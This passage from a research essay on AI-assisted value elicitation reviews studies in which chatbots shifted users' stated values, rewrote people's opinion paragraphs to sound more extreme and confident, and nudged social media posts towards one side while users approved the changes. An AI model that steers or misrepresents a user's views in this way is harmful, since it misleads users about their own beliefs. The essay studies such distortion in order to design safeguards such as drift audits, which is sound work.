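Participants' advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The difference was about five to seven percentage points of the distinct content words in the advice. Participants reused words rather than copying passages, since the longest run of shared content words averaged fewer than two. The amount of reuse did not explain how far their values shifted, so the experiment does not directly support the idea that people absorbed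 values along with the model's vocabulary.

### Possible explanations for the shift

Rahman and colleagues think the search for an explanation should start with the models' own leanings. Other researchers have repeatedly found that commercial models' responses reflect priorities typical of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, as would be expected if these leanings caused the shift. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not vary the models' leanings or connect particular replies to the shift.

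Extra time and effort might also explain the shift. People who talked with a chatbot spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read the fixed text, and they had to write messages as well as read. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of conversation from that of extra thinking. Someone who typed five messages without getting a reply might have shifted too. The number of words the model wrote made no detectable difference, which suggests that people didn't shift simply because they read more AI text.

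The live models may also have caused the shift by introducing new considerations, which only they could do. In all three dilemmas, the person asking for advice stood to gain personally, and a reply meant to help that person could easily dwell on what they wanted. If the models did this, their helpfulness would have been enough to produce the shift without any general preference for achievement. Researchers could test this by analyzing which considerations the models raised and how much space they gave each one.

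Wording might have contributed too, but this experiment did not isolate its effect, because no group received the same considerations in different vocabulary. The prompt named no values, but it did not stop a model from calling the senior job an "opportunity" or a parent's wishes "pressure". The experiment therefore tested a non-directive role, not neutral language. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, researchers could write the same considerations in a plain version and a loaded version, then randomly assign people to read one.

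The experiment supports the conclusion that a live conversation and a prompt that ruled out recommendations together temporarily changed how people reported their values, compared with reading a fixed text. Measuring the total effect of using AI would have required another group that worked on the second dilemma without AI.

Rahman and colleagues cite two other experiments, which are harder to compare. In a 2025 study by Wise and colleagues, a chatbot prompted to stay neutral still moved people's preferences after a short exchange. In a 2026 study by Teng and colleagues, chatbots prompted to shift moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. The results need not conflict, because the neutral chats in the second study were about unrelated subjects, so the chatbot had no chance to emphasise some parts of the dilemma over others.

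The study also leaves unclear how the user in the promotion example would be affected, because all the participants were advising strangers. Someone deciding about their own father and job offer knows more about the situation, which could help them resist a poor suggestion, but they might also talk for longer, reveal more and come back every evening. Rahman and colleagues suggest that personal stakes might make the effect larger or more lasting, but they did not test this.

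### Plain words and uneven attention

A rule against loaded vocabulary can remove the praise in "devoted" and the criticism in "cling". It can't make a model ask about the right things. Suppose a system sends the user four questions over the course of a conversation:

1. "What does the new job pay?"
2. "What would you do there from day to day?"
3. "Where could it lead in five years?"
4. "What do you and your dad usually do on Thursdays?"

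All four questions use plain words, recommend nothing and name no values, so they would comply with the prompt in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But three of them are about the job, and none is about being scared. By the end, the user has thought about the new job three times as much as about their father, and may well write a value statement about building a career. If another system asked three questions about the father and one about pay, in equally plain language, the same user might write about family.

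The imbalance can be the same for everyone. In the thinking-partner experiment, a model's replies to different people about the same dilemma scored 0.88 to 0.90 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical in meaning, while the people's own messages scored 0.49 to 0.56. Long texts about one subject tend to score high on such measures, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Even so, conversations that felt individual to each user may have covered much the same topics.

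Telling the model to be balanced does little to limit steering, because a prompt can't list every consideration that might matter to a user. Asking the same number of questions about each side isn't neutral either. A user who has already decided that money doesn't matter should not have to spend half the conversation on pay.

The user's own draft is a better reference for balancing the system's questions. The system can ask about everything in the draft before raising anything new, and label each new topic as its own suggestion: "You haven't mentioned pay. Does it matter here?" It can also add a count of its questions on each topic to its record of which prompt came before each addition. In the example above, that record would show that the system introduced pay and the five-year prospects but never asked about the user's fear. If the user then writes "I want a job that leads somewhere",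 the system can show them its question about the next five years and ask whether they would have thought of this without being asked.

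## Studies of offering several contrasting formulations

Even when a system asks its questions carefully, it usually ends by giving the user a sentence to approve. If it offers only one, that sentence acts as a default, and the user has nothing to compare it to. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) watched eight technology professionals write rules to improve chatbots. Participants sometimes found it hard to imagine a better reply, even when they thought the chatbot's reply was only passable. A statement like "I value family over career advancement" is also passable, with nothing obviously wrong in it, so the user has no particular reason to look for what it leaves out.

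Contrasting formulations might weaken the default because the differences between the sentences show what each one omits.

### Three meanings and three paraphrases

In the promotion example, the system could offer these:

- "I want to keep Thursdays with my dad, whatever job I have."
- "I don't want to do that job, even with my Thursdays free."
- "I can't tell yet whether it's the Thursdays or the job itself."

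The Thursdays sentence is about a particular ritual with a parent. The job sentence is about reluctance to take on a role, and it states that the ritual is not the obstacle. The undecided sentence lets the user answer that they are unsure.

A designer can check that the options differ in meaning by looking for an event that people who hold them would respond to differently. Suppose the employer promises to keep Thursdays free. Someone who meant the Thursdays sentence can now accept the promotion, but someone who meant the job sentence will still refuse it. Someone undecided may learn something by noticing whether the offer is a relief.

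It is hard to think of a situation in which people would act differently depending on whether they held "Family comes first for me", "I put my family before my career" or "Being there for my family matters more to me than getting ahead". The user can choose the one that sounds best, but every choice makes the same statement. Offering all three may even be worse than offering one, since feeling free to choose can strengthen self-persuasion.

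### One, three or six suggestions

Simply adding options does not make people rely less on an AI's wording. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a manager. For each email, participants saw a different number of suggestions at a time (none, one, three or six), and the researchers balanced the order. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, an early model much weaker than today's.

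| Average result | One phrase | Three phrases | Six phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people accepted a phrase | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that people then edited | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Words in the email that came from suggestions | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Seconds spent on the email | 188 | 209 | 247 |

The emails averaged 46 words, so nearly half the text came from the model when people were offered three phrases. The number of phrases had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were the author.

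Buschek and colleagues conclude that a choice helps people find the right phrase. That may be so, but a longer list is also more likely to include a phrase that is merely not wrong, and the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study often accepted such phrases. Buschek and colleagues' experiment tested the number of options rather than contrast, because the phrases were the model's most likely continuations and nobody had selected them to differ from one another. It also used routine emails. Still, it gives designers a reason to worry about menus of paraphrases, which could put more of the AI's language into a value statement than a single suggestion would.

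### Laying out the options

The system first has to decide what to vary. The three sentences above vary the reason for refusing. They could instead vary in breadth ("my dad", "my parents", "family") or in firmness ("always", "for now"). If everything varies at once, the user's choice is hard to interpret. A user who prefers "For now I'd like to keep Thursdays with Dad" to "I'll always put family first" may be rejecting "always", "family" or both. A sensible starting point is whatever the user said they were unsure about, which here is the reason.

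The options should be equally long and equally warm. In the email study, each extra character raised a phrase's chance of selection by 2.0% in lists of three and 1.3% in lists of six. Longer phrases save more typing, so these figures may not apply to complete statements, but length is easy to control. All three sentences in the example have 12 words. Warmth takes more care to match. A system could easily write "I treasure my Thursdays with Dad" next to "I'm not sure", so the uncertain option should be written out as fully as the others.

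The order of options also affects which ones people choose. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) examined an experiment in which Americans picked the most important qualities for a child to have from a printed list. People were more likely to pick a quality when it appeared near the top. This task is closer to stating personal values than those in most wording experiments. Buschek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in lists of three phrases, where the top phrase received about 43% of selections and the bottom one about 24%. But their system listed the likeliest phrase first, so quality may explain part of that gap.

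Random order evens this out across users, but it doesn't protect a person who sees the Thursdays sentence first. The system can show that person the options again the next day in a different order and ask about any change in their choice.

Rejecting every option should be as easy as accepting one. If "None of these" opens an empty box that the user must fill before continuing, a tired user will probably settle for the sentence closest to their view. One click should be enough to reject them all, and filling in the box should be optional.

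Users also need to be able to pick more than one option, since someone can love the Thursdays and dislike the job. Single-choice buttons would force them to leave out one of two true reasons. If the user picks both, the system can ask whether they would take the job if they could keep the Thursdays.

### Noticing what a sentence lacks

The best evidence for contrast comes from the main experiment by Petridis and colleagues. Fourteen technology professionals spent 20 minutes writing rules for each of two chatbots, a holiday planner and a meal planner. For one chatbot, they saw a single reply at a time and wrote the rules themselves. For the other, they saw three candidate replies, could praise, criticise or rewrite any of them, and got a draft rule based on their feedback.

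People wrote an average of 6.78 rules with the fuller tool and 4.42 without it. When they saw one reply at a time, they mostly wrote a rule only if the reply was very bad. One person said, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me."

Another participant had told the holiday chatbot that she was travelling with two young children. When she later asked about hikes, only one of the three replies mentioned that its suggestions suited young children. Seeing this, she wrote a rule telling the chatbot to use what people had already told it. The other two replies contained no error that would have alerted her to the problem, and she said of the single-reply version, "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing."

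This supports the idea that contrast exposes omissions, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of contrast because the simpler version also lacked the tools for turning feedback into rules. Participants were designing a product for other people, and the task did not involve their own values.

The tool offered AI-written reasons for liking or disliking a reply. Participants used one of these reasons for 37 of the 40 rules that came from praise, but supplied their own for 20 of the 28 that came from criticism. Some of the AI's criticisms may have been poor, but the difference still suggests that a system should ask people what each sentence gets wrong before it asks which one fits.

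An older experiment suggests that people need to consider a specific alternative, not just try to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. Such readers tend to find fault with whichever study contradicts their view. Telling participants to be as fair as possible did little to reduce this bias, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed it.

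The participants were judging evidence about a policy rather than explaining their own motives, but a system can easily use the same method. If it asks, "Suppose the Thursdays weren't the reason. What else could it be?", the user has to produce the alternative, so the system adds less content than it would by offering a menu of options.

### Why a model's alternatives tend to be alike

A system that shows a menu of value statements needs alternatives that differ, but asking a model for a statement three times may well produce three paraphrases. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between replies. After this second stage, called post-training, a model's answers to the same prompt often cluster around a few typical ones, which researchers call mode collapse.

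In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to the people who rate the replies, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. Across 6,874 pairs of replies rated equally correct, raters tended to find the reply that a model without post-training was more likely to write more helpful.

*Verbalized Sampling* shows mathematically how raters' mild preference for typical text can become a strong one in the trained model. When several replies are equally good, training on the raters' judgements raises each reply's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. Here α is the strength of the raters' preference, which the paper estimates at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the model used for comparison. β is a training setting that controls how strongly the model is held to its original behaviour.

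As an invented example, suppose the original model would write about family in general 60% of the time, about the Thursdays 30% and about not wanting the job 10%. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so the shares are squared and rescaled to 78%, 20% and 2%. If a system then asked for one sentence three times, all three would be about family in general almost half the time, up from about a fifth with the original model.

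In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed this process in Olmo 3, a family of openly published models. They collected 16 answers to each prompt at successive stages of training. In the two versions that went through the full process, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.32 to about 0.12, while variety in vocabulary stayed level or rose, so the models were increasingly saying similar things in different words.

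Prompts about contested topics were among the worst affected, with a fall of 78% in one version. That version's answers still contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that collapse is not inevitable, since some combinations of model and training data produce answers that are too varied.

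Using several models may not make the formulations much more varied. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, scored the similarity of answers to 100 open-ended requests. Average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, they typically scored about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of repetition.

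Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains after this correction. They also point out that nobody had measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary. An answer like "Family comes first" may be common among people too.

Their criticism implies that a developer can't rely on a similarity score to confirm that the options in a menu differ in meaning. The Thursdays sentence and the job sentence share a subject and several words, so they might score as near-duplicates even though they would lead to opposite decisions. Asking what event would distinguish them is slower but more reliable.

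### Getting different alternatives from a model

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers in one request, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not be responsible for the gain, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, or slightly worse. A system that does use the method should never show users the probabilities, because a sentence marked "45% likely" would become the default again.

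Rewording the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors and told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a finished model can't by itself solve the loss of variety. Their main evidence is that switching off a model's written reasoning did not restore variety. Asking for a list is a different remedy, and the findings are compatible if prompting recovers only some of the lost variety.

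In value elicitation, drawing contrasting formulations from what the user has already said is easier than relying on the model to invent them. The system can write one sentence each about the Thursdays, the fear and the doubt in the user's message, then offer the sentences as a menu. Offering a menu serves a different purpose from privately generating several versions and keeping the one that distorts the message least.

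### How a menu limits the answer

The main objection is that a menu still limits the range of possible answers. Suppose the user dreads the promotion because it would make them their closest friend's manager. None of the three sentences mentions this, but "I don't want to do that job" is close enough to accept. The email study lends the objection some support, since people offered more phrases used more of them and edited less.

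Contrast helps people notice what they do not mean. A user who reads the sentence about the job might object, "No, I'd like the job. I just don't want to be Sam's boss." That answer was not among the formulations offered, and the user might not have reached it by reading only the sentence about family. The example of the participant with two young children shows that a comparison can prompt this kind of recognition.

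The objection is stronger, and the reply weaker, when the system asks users to choose a sentence rather than find fault with the ones offered. It is therefore safer to ask users to criticize the sentences on a menu, and to show the menu only after they have saved a draft and had a chance to add to it. Even then, users will be arguing about topics the system picked, much as writers who rejected an autocomplete suggestion went on writing about its subject.

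These experiments can't settle whether offering contrasting formulations limits steering, because they did not measure how faithfully the resulting text reflected people's values. Buschek and colleagues counted accepted phrases, and Petridis and colleagues counted rules and asked people how useful the tool was. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* and observe that researchers have largely judged AI writing tools by usability and efficiency.

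Researchers could test the objection directly. Each person would first write a private statement about a real decision. The system would then show them a menu that included a close match to their statement, except for a random half of participants, who would see something else in its place. If most people in that half chose "None of these", the menu would be doing little harm. If they settled for a similar sentence and still defended it a week later, the menu would have changed their answer.

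## Experiments in which people approve an AI's version of their view

As a last safeguard, many designs ask the user something like "Does this capture what you mean?" This check takes little effort, and users seem to be the right people to make it, since they know best what they meant. If the check worked well, earlier mistakes would matter much less. A system could turn "Thursdays with my dad" into "family", and the user would change it back.

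The largest test of whether people do this used political opinions and not personal values.

### Editing and choosing an AI paragraph

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,501 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant considered three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

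A model then wrote its own paragraph. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, all widely available in June 2025, and gave the model either the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, chosen at random. When they gave it the paragraph, they told it to either "improve" or "rewrite" it.

The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They changed it in 23% of cases, and most changes were minor. The median edited paragraph still matched the AI's at 96% on a character-by-character measure, roughly equivalent to changing five words in 125. The researchers then asked which version the writers preferred for explaining their opinion to someone. Writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph, with any edits they had made, in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no strict preference in the rest.

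This is discouraging for anyone who hopes drafting first will protect people from an AI's wording. Most writers preferred the AI's version even though they had already written their own paragraph and choosing the AI's saved them no work. The study had no group that saw the AI's text first, so we can't tell whether drafting made adoption less common. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because writers edited its paragraph and not their own, as in Agudo and colleagues' guilt experiments.

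### How readers judged the approved text

Röttger and colleagues tested whether the AI's paragraphs conveyed the same opinions as the writers' own, in which case high approval would be harmless. Without mentioning AI, they had 10,017 other people rate both kinds of paragraph on 29 qualities, with about ten readers per paragraph. The main comparison excluded cases where writers had strictly preferred their own version, so it covers text that people would plausibly have used.

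With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8 points) and slightly less open to changing their minds (0.8 points). Their writing seemed clearer (9.5 points) and more informative (23.4 points). Readers also saw more hope and less anger in it.

The change in confidence is the most worrying for value elicitation because it was largest for the least confident writers. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th percentile. Chance may explain part of this gap, since a paragraph that happened to draw unusually harsh readers would tend to be followed by a better-rated one, with or without AI. But confidence ratings also covered a narrower range with AI, so hesitant writers probably did lose some of their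 hesitation. The user in the promotion example, who is "not sure if that's noble or just scared", would be one of these hesitant writers.

How much the AI changed depended on what it had to work from.

| What the model received | Average distortion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, told to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, told to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

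These averages cover 20 qualities and ignore the direction of change, so they include changes that writers welcomed, such as greater clarity. Even so, they are a good reason for designers to pass the user's whole message to the model. Bullet points hardly helped, although they contained the writer's reasons. Perhaps they lose the words that show how strongly someone holds a view. "Thursdays with Dad" and "might be scared" could be notes for a confident paragraph or a doubtful one. "Improve" also seems a poor choice of word for a prompt, since it came with slightly more distortion than "rewrite".

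Readers acted on these impressions. In one follow-up study, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer, and gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence for the paragraphs that the AI had distorted most and 0.58 pence for those it had distorted least. In another study, of 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive than the writers' own only where distortion was high. However, the researchers didn't assign distortion at random, and the most distorted pairs probably included many weak human paragraphs, which would have earned less trust than any competent rewrite.

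The most important reader of a value statement is usually the person who approved it, but Röttger and colleagues didn't measure whether writers later held their opinions more firmly. Their experiments show a change in how people came across, but don't show whether their beliefs changed.

### Writers who thought the AI said it better

The writers might object to the word "distortion". In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said they did so because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. That is about a third of all cases, which is too many to dismiss as laziness.

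The people who approved the AI's version may well have been right. People often have a view before they can express it, and a paragraph typed for an online study may understate what its writer thinks. In that case, the AI's version, which readers found more confident, was closer to the writer's view than the original was. A user who reads "I'm afraid of failing at something my father would be proud of" and says "yes, that's it" may have found words they had been looking for.

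Röttger and colleagues report evidence against this as a general explanation. They compared readers' impressions of writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. If the AI had usually recovered what writers meant, accuracy should have improved. This comparison isn't decisive, because people can misjudge their own confidence, and it doesn't test whether the paragraph gave the writer's real reasons. But the writers' answers provide a standard independent of both texts, unlike the writer's preference or a comparison of the paragraphs.

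The preference question also encouraged people to think about an audience. People explaining an opinion to someone else reasonably want to sound clear and well informed, and writers strongly welcomed help with that. On a 100-point acceptance scale, they rated AI making their writing clearer at 80.8 on average, but AI making their politics seem more extreme at only 35.0. They then approved text that did both. People writing a private value statement have less need to impress anyone, so accepting more extreme politics in exchange for clearer writing would make less sense there.

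People may also assume that well-written prose is accurate. One of the writers interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said "the writing is so superior with the assistant, whether it's negative or positive", and such admiration led some participants to treat the AI as an expert. In scientific writing, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts than to human ones, mainly because of qualities such as readability rather than their beliefs about AI. Authors with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI's abstracts more. Expertise may therefore help, and more people are experts on their own lives than on vaccination policy. But they can know the facts of their lives and still be unsure what those facts mean, as in the promotion example.

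So the AI's version was probably better for some writers and worse for others, and we can't tell from their approval which writers it helped. We can't tell from a low edit rate either, because people leave text alone both when it is right and when it merely reads well.

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check more carefully when the stakes are real. A personal decision would raise the stakes, but a user at the end of a long conversation may be eager to finish and so check less carefully.

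### Warnings and instructions to preserve meaning

In a second study, Röttger and colleagues tested whether telling writers what to look for would make them less likely to approve distorted text. They had 669 new writers follow the same procedure, and most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the notice described changes that writers tend to dislike ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), changes they tend to like, or both. No version reliably affected how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Each group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect, but warnings about biased autocomplete also failed.

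In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried instructing the model instead. They focused on the tendency to make opinions seem more extreme, and gave the models only bullet points, where this tendency was strongest. They added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. The distortion was 7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .08). The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the distortion remained.

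In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave similar instructions to nine models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna. The models had to improve social media posts on subjects such as feminism, atheism and climate change while preserving each post's voice and meaning. Programs trained on posts with known stances then scored the texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, mostly in the same direction on a given subject. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

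These shifts differ from the ones in the British study. A model can make everyone sound more extreme, or it can lean towards one side, which exaggerates some people's views and understates others'. A system for eliciting values could do either. It might make every user sound more certain, or it might make devoted sons sound more devoted and ambitious sons sound less ambitious.

A developer also can't reliably predict the lean of a model's edits by asking the model for its opinion. Across models and topics, stated opinions and editing biases correlated only moderately (0.41). The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction. A chart of a model's stated values, like the one Gao and colleagues showed to writers, could therefore mislead users about how the model will edit their writing.

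Tsirtsis and colleagues did not ask writers to approve the results. Their programs judged each text by how similar it was to typical supporting and opposing posts, so some changes in style may have been counted as changes in opinion. To check for this, they told models to adopt various ideological viewpoints. The measured shifts changed as expected, which suggests that the scores track opinion to some extent.

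Even very narrow instructions may not stop a model from changing what a user means. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for minimal edits still changed the meaning substantially. By contrast, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and concluded that models retain the core content of what they polish while making styles more alike. The findings are easier to reconcile if "core content" means the subject and main claim. For example, a model's rewrite might read, "I'm turning down the promotion to protect my time with my father." This keeps the core of the user's message but removes the doubt that led the user to ask for help.

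### Choosing the least distorting version

Since warnings and instructions did little, Röttger and colleagues tried having the model write several paragraphs and showing the writer only the one that seemed closest to their own stance. This is called reranking. It relies on reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate a text. The procedure had five steps:

1. Using ratings from the main study, the researchers trained one reward model to read a paragraph and predict where readers would place the writer's stance from 0 to 100. They trained another to read a writer's bullet points and predict where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have written alone. This second prediction was the target.
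2. When a new writer supplied bullet points, the assistant produced ten candidate paragraphs by verbalised sampling.
3. The first reward model predicted a stance for each candidate.
4. The system calculated how much further each candidate lay from the neutral midpoint of 50 than the target did: δ = |candidate − 50| − |target − 50|. A positive δ means that the candidate would seem more extreme than the writer's own paragraph.
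5. It multiplied the size of the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then chose the candidate with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the target is 70, and the system must choose between candidates at 78 and 60. The first is 8 points too extreme, for a penalty of 0.688 × 8, or about 5.5. The second is 10 points too moderate, for a penalty of 0.448 × 10, or about 4.5. The system would show the second, even though it is further from the target, because writers minded understatement less than exaggeration.

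Reranking reduced the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, a cut of 54.6%. It worked much better than the 113-word instruction and didn't require writers to notice anything. But writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Röttger and colleagues think the decline came from side effects of choosing less extreme paragraphs. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find the writer confident and clear, so this choice reduced the AI's boost to confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Verbalised sampling might also have contributed, because the ten candidates were generated with a different kind of request from the one used for ordinary paragraphs, and the researchers didn't test that request separately.

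Whatever the cause, developers who judge assistants by user approval would have rejected the more faithful one. Approval is therefore a risky target for a system that writes value statements. A developer who tests two versions and keeps the one whose statements users approve more often could easily choose the one that writes "I value family over career advancement" over the one that keeps the user's doubt.

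The method would also need changes before it could handle values. The reward models' predictions were off by an average of 6.2 points for paragraphs and 9.3 for bullet points, so the system could halve the average distortion and still choose badly for many individuals. The formula measures only how extreme a stance is, not which side it is on, so a candidate at 30 would get a perfect score when the target is 70. That is unlikely to matter when the model has the writer's reasons, but the score also doesn't measure what a statement is about. If a user wrote about their father, a statement about family in general could still match their level of conviction exactly. A developer could use reranking to preserve hesitation if people first rated several thousand value statements, but would need another method to keep the statement about the same subject.

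### People who defend an answer they never gave

The low edit rate could mean that writers noticed the changes and didn't mind, but research on choice blindness suggests they may not have noticed. Choice blindness is the failure to detect that someone has replaced your choice with another. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected.

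Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the idea to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard with a patch of glue on the back. When people turned the first page over, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the glue and came off the page, exposing reversed versions underneath. In the email statement, for example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", but the person's rating was still beside it.

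The researchers then asked people to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. The researchers had reversed two of the three. After each reading, the experimenter summed up with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", which is close to asking "Does this capture what you mean?"

People corrected 47% of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know which answers had been reversed judged that 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed about a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

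Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may reveal a flexibility that is sometimes sensible, given how complicated the issues are. They don't conclude that the participants had no real attitudes. Some participants may also have trusted a page that seemed to be in their own handwriting, which was reasonable because writing on paper doesn't normally change.

The nearest test with AI text is *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), an experiment on the kind of judgements that developers use to train models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After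 the swap, they praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

Some of this silence may be politeness or indifference. Nine people in Wu's experiment described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards but had said nothing about any of them at the time. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025) measured people's pupils during similar tasks and argue that some participants detect a change without reporting it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. For a value statement, it makes little difference whether the user missed the change or noticed it and said nothing, because the system saves the same sentence.

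Neither Hall and colleagues nor Wu altered words that people had written themselves. Their participants rated the researchers' statements or judged unfamiliar answers. A user checking a version of their own words would surely notice if "I'd miss Thursdays with my dad" became "I wouldn't miss Thursdays with my dad", but might not notice if "just scared" became "scared". Operators could measure how often users notice such changes. With users' prior consent, a system would occasionally introduce a known error into a statement, such as leaving out a doubt or adding "always", and reveal it after the user had answered. The share of errors that users caught would show how reliable their approval of other statements is.

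### Asking for more than a yes

Asking people to explain their approval is only a partial remedy, since people in the choice blindness experiments readily gave reasons for answers that were not theirs. In Wu's study, when people didn't notice that an answer had been swapped, their justifications were as long as those for their own answers and took as much time to write.

The source of a user's reasons is more useful to a system than how convincing they sound. Wu sorted people's justifications by whether they matched the response on the screen, matched the one the person had originally chosen, or were too vague to match either. A system could sort its users' reasons the same way. If a user accepts "I value family over career advancement" because "family is the most important thing in life", the reason only repeats the statement, and the system should ask another question. If the user says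 "because Dad's eyesight is going and I don't know how many Thursdays we have", the reason draws on something that isn't in the statement, and the system could use it to improve the statement.

The system can also record how sure the user is before it writes anything. It might ask "How sure are you about why you keep saying no?" and save the answer, such as 30 out of 100. Later, it can show the user the finished statement and ask how sure its writer sounds. If the user says 90, the statement sounds 60 points more certain than the user first reported and may overstate their certainty. The system can point out the gap without claiming to know which figure is right. This method borrows the comparison with self-reports from Röttger and colleagues, and it checks certainty, the quality that AI paragraphs changed most for hesitant writers.

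The final question should also make it easy to object. "Does this capture what you mean?" encourages people to say yes, and disagreeing can feel like criticising someone's work. "I've probably got something wrong here. What is it?" presupposes a mistake. The experiments by Marchant and colleagues give some reason to expect that people will make more corrections when a source seems fallible, although the pop-up notices about AI's tendencies produced no reliable increase. A question about a particular sentence may work better than a notice about AI in general, but these studies didn't test that.

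Such questions need to come while users can still see their original words. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people developed ideas alone and with a chatbot, then tried to identify the source of each a week later. They were less accurate for work they had done with AI.

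## Measuring how far a statement has drifted from the original words

Since people often approve rewrites that change their meaning, a system needs another way to find the changes. A drift audit sets the value statement beside the original words and compares them claim by claim:

1. The system saves the original words before it supplies any content, and nobody edits that copy.
2. An auditor, either a person or a program, splits both texts into claims small enough to be true or false on their own.
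3. The auditor looks for each original claim in the statement and marks it kept, generalised or dropped, then looks for each of the statement's claims in the original and marks it supported or added.
4. The system shows the user the results and asks about the changes.

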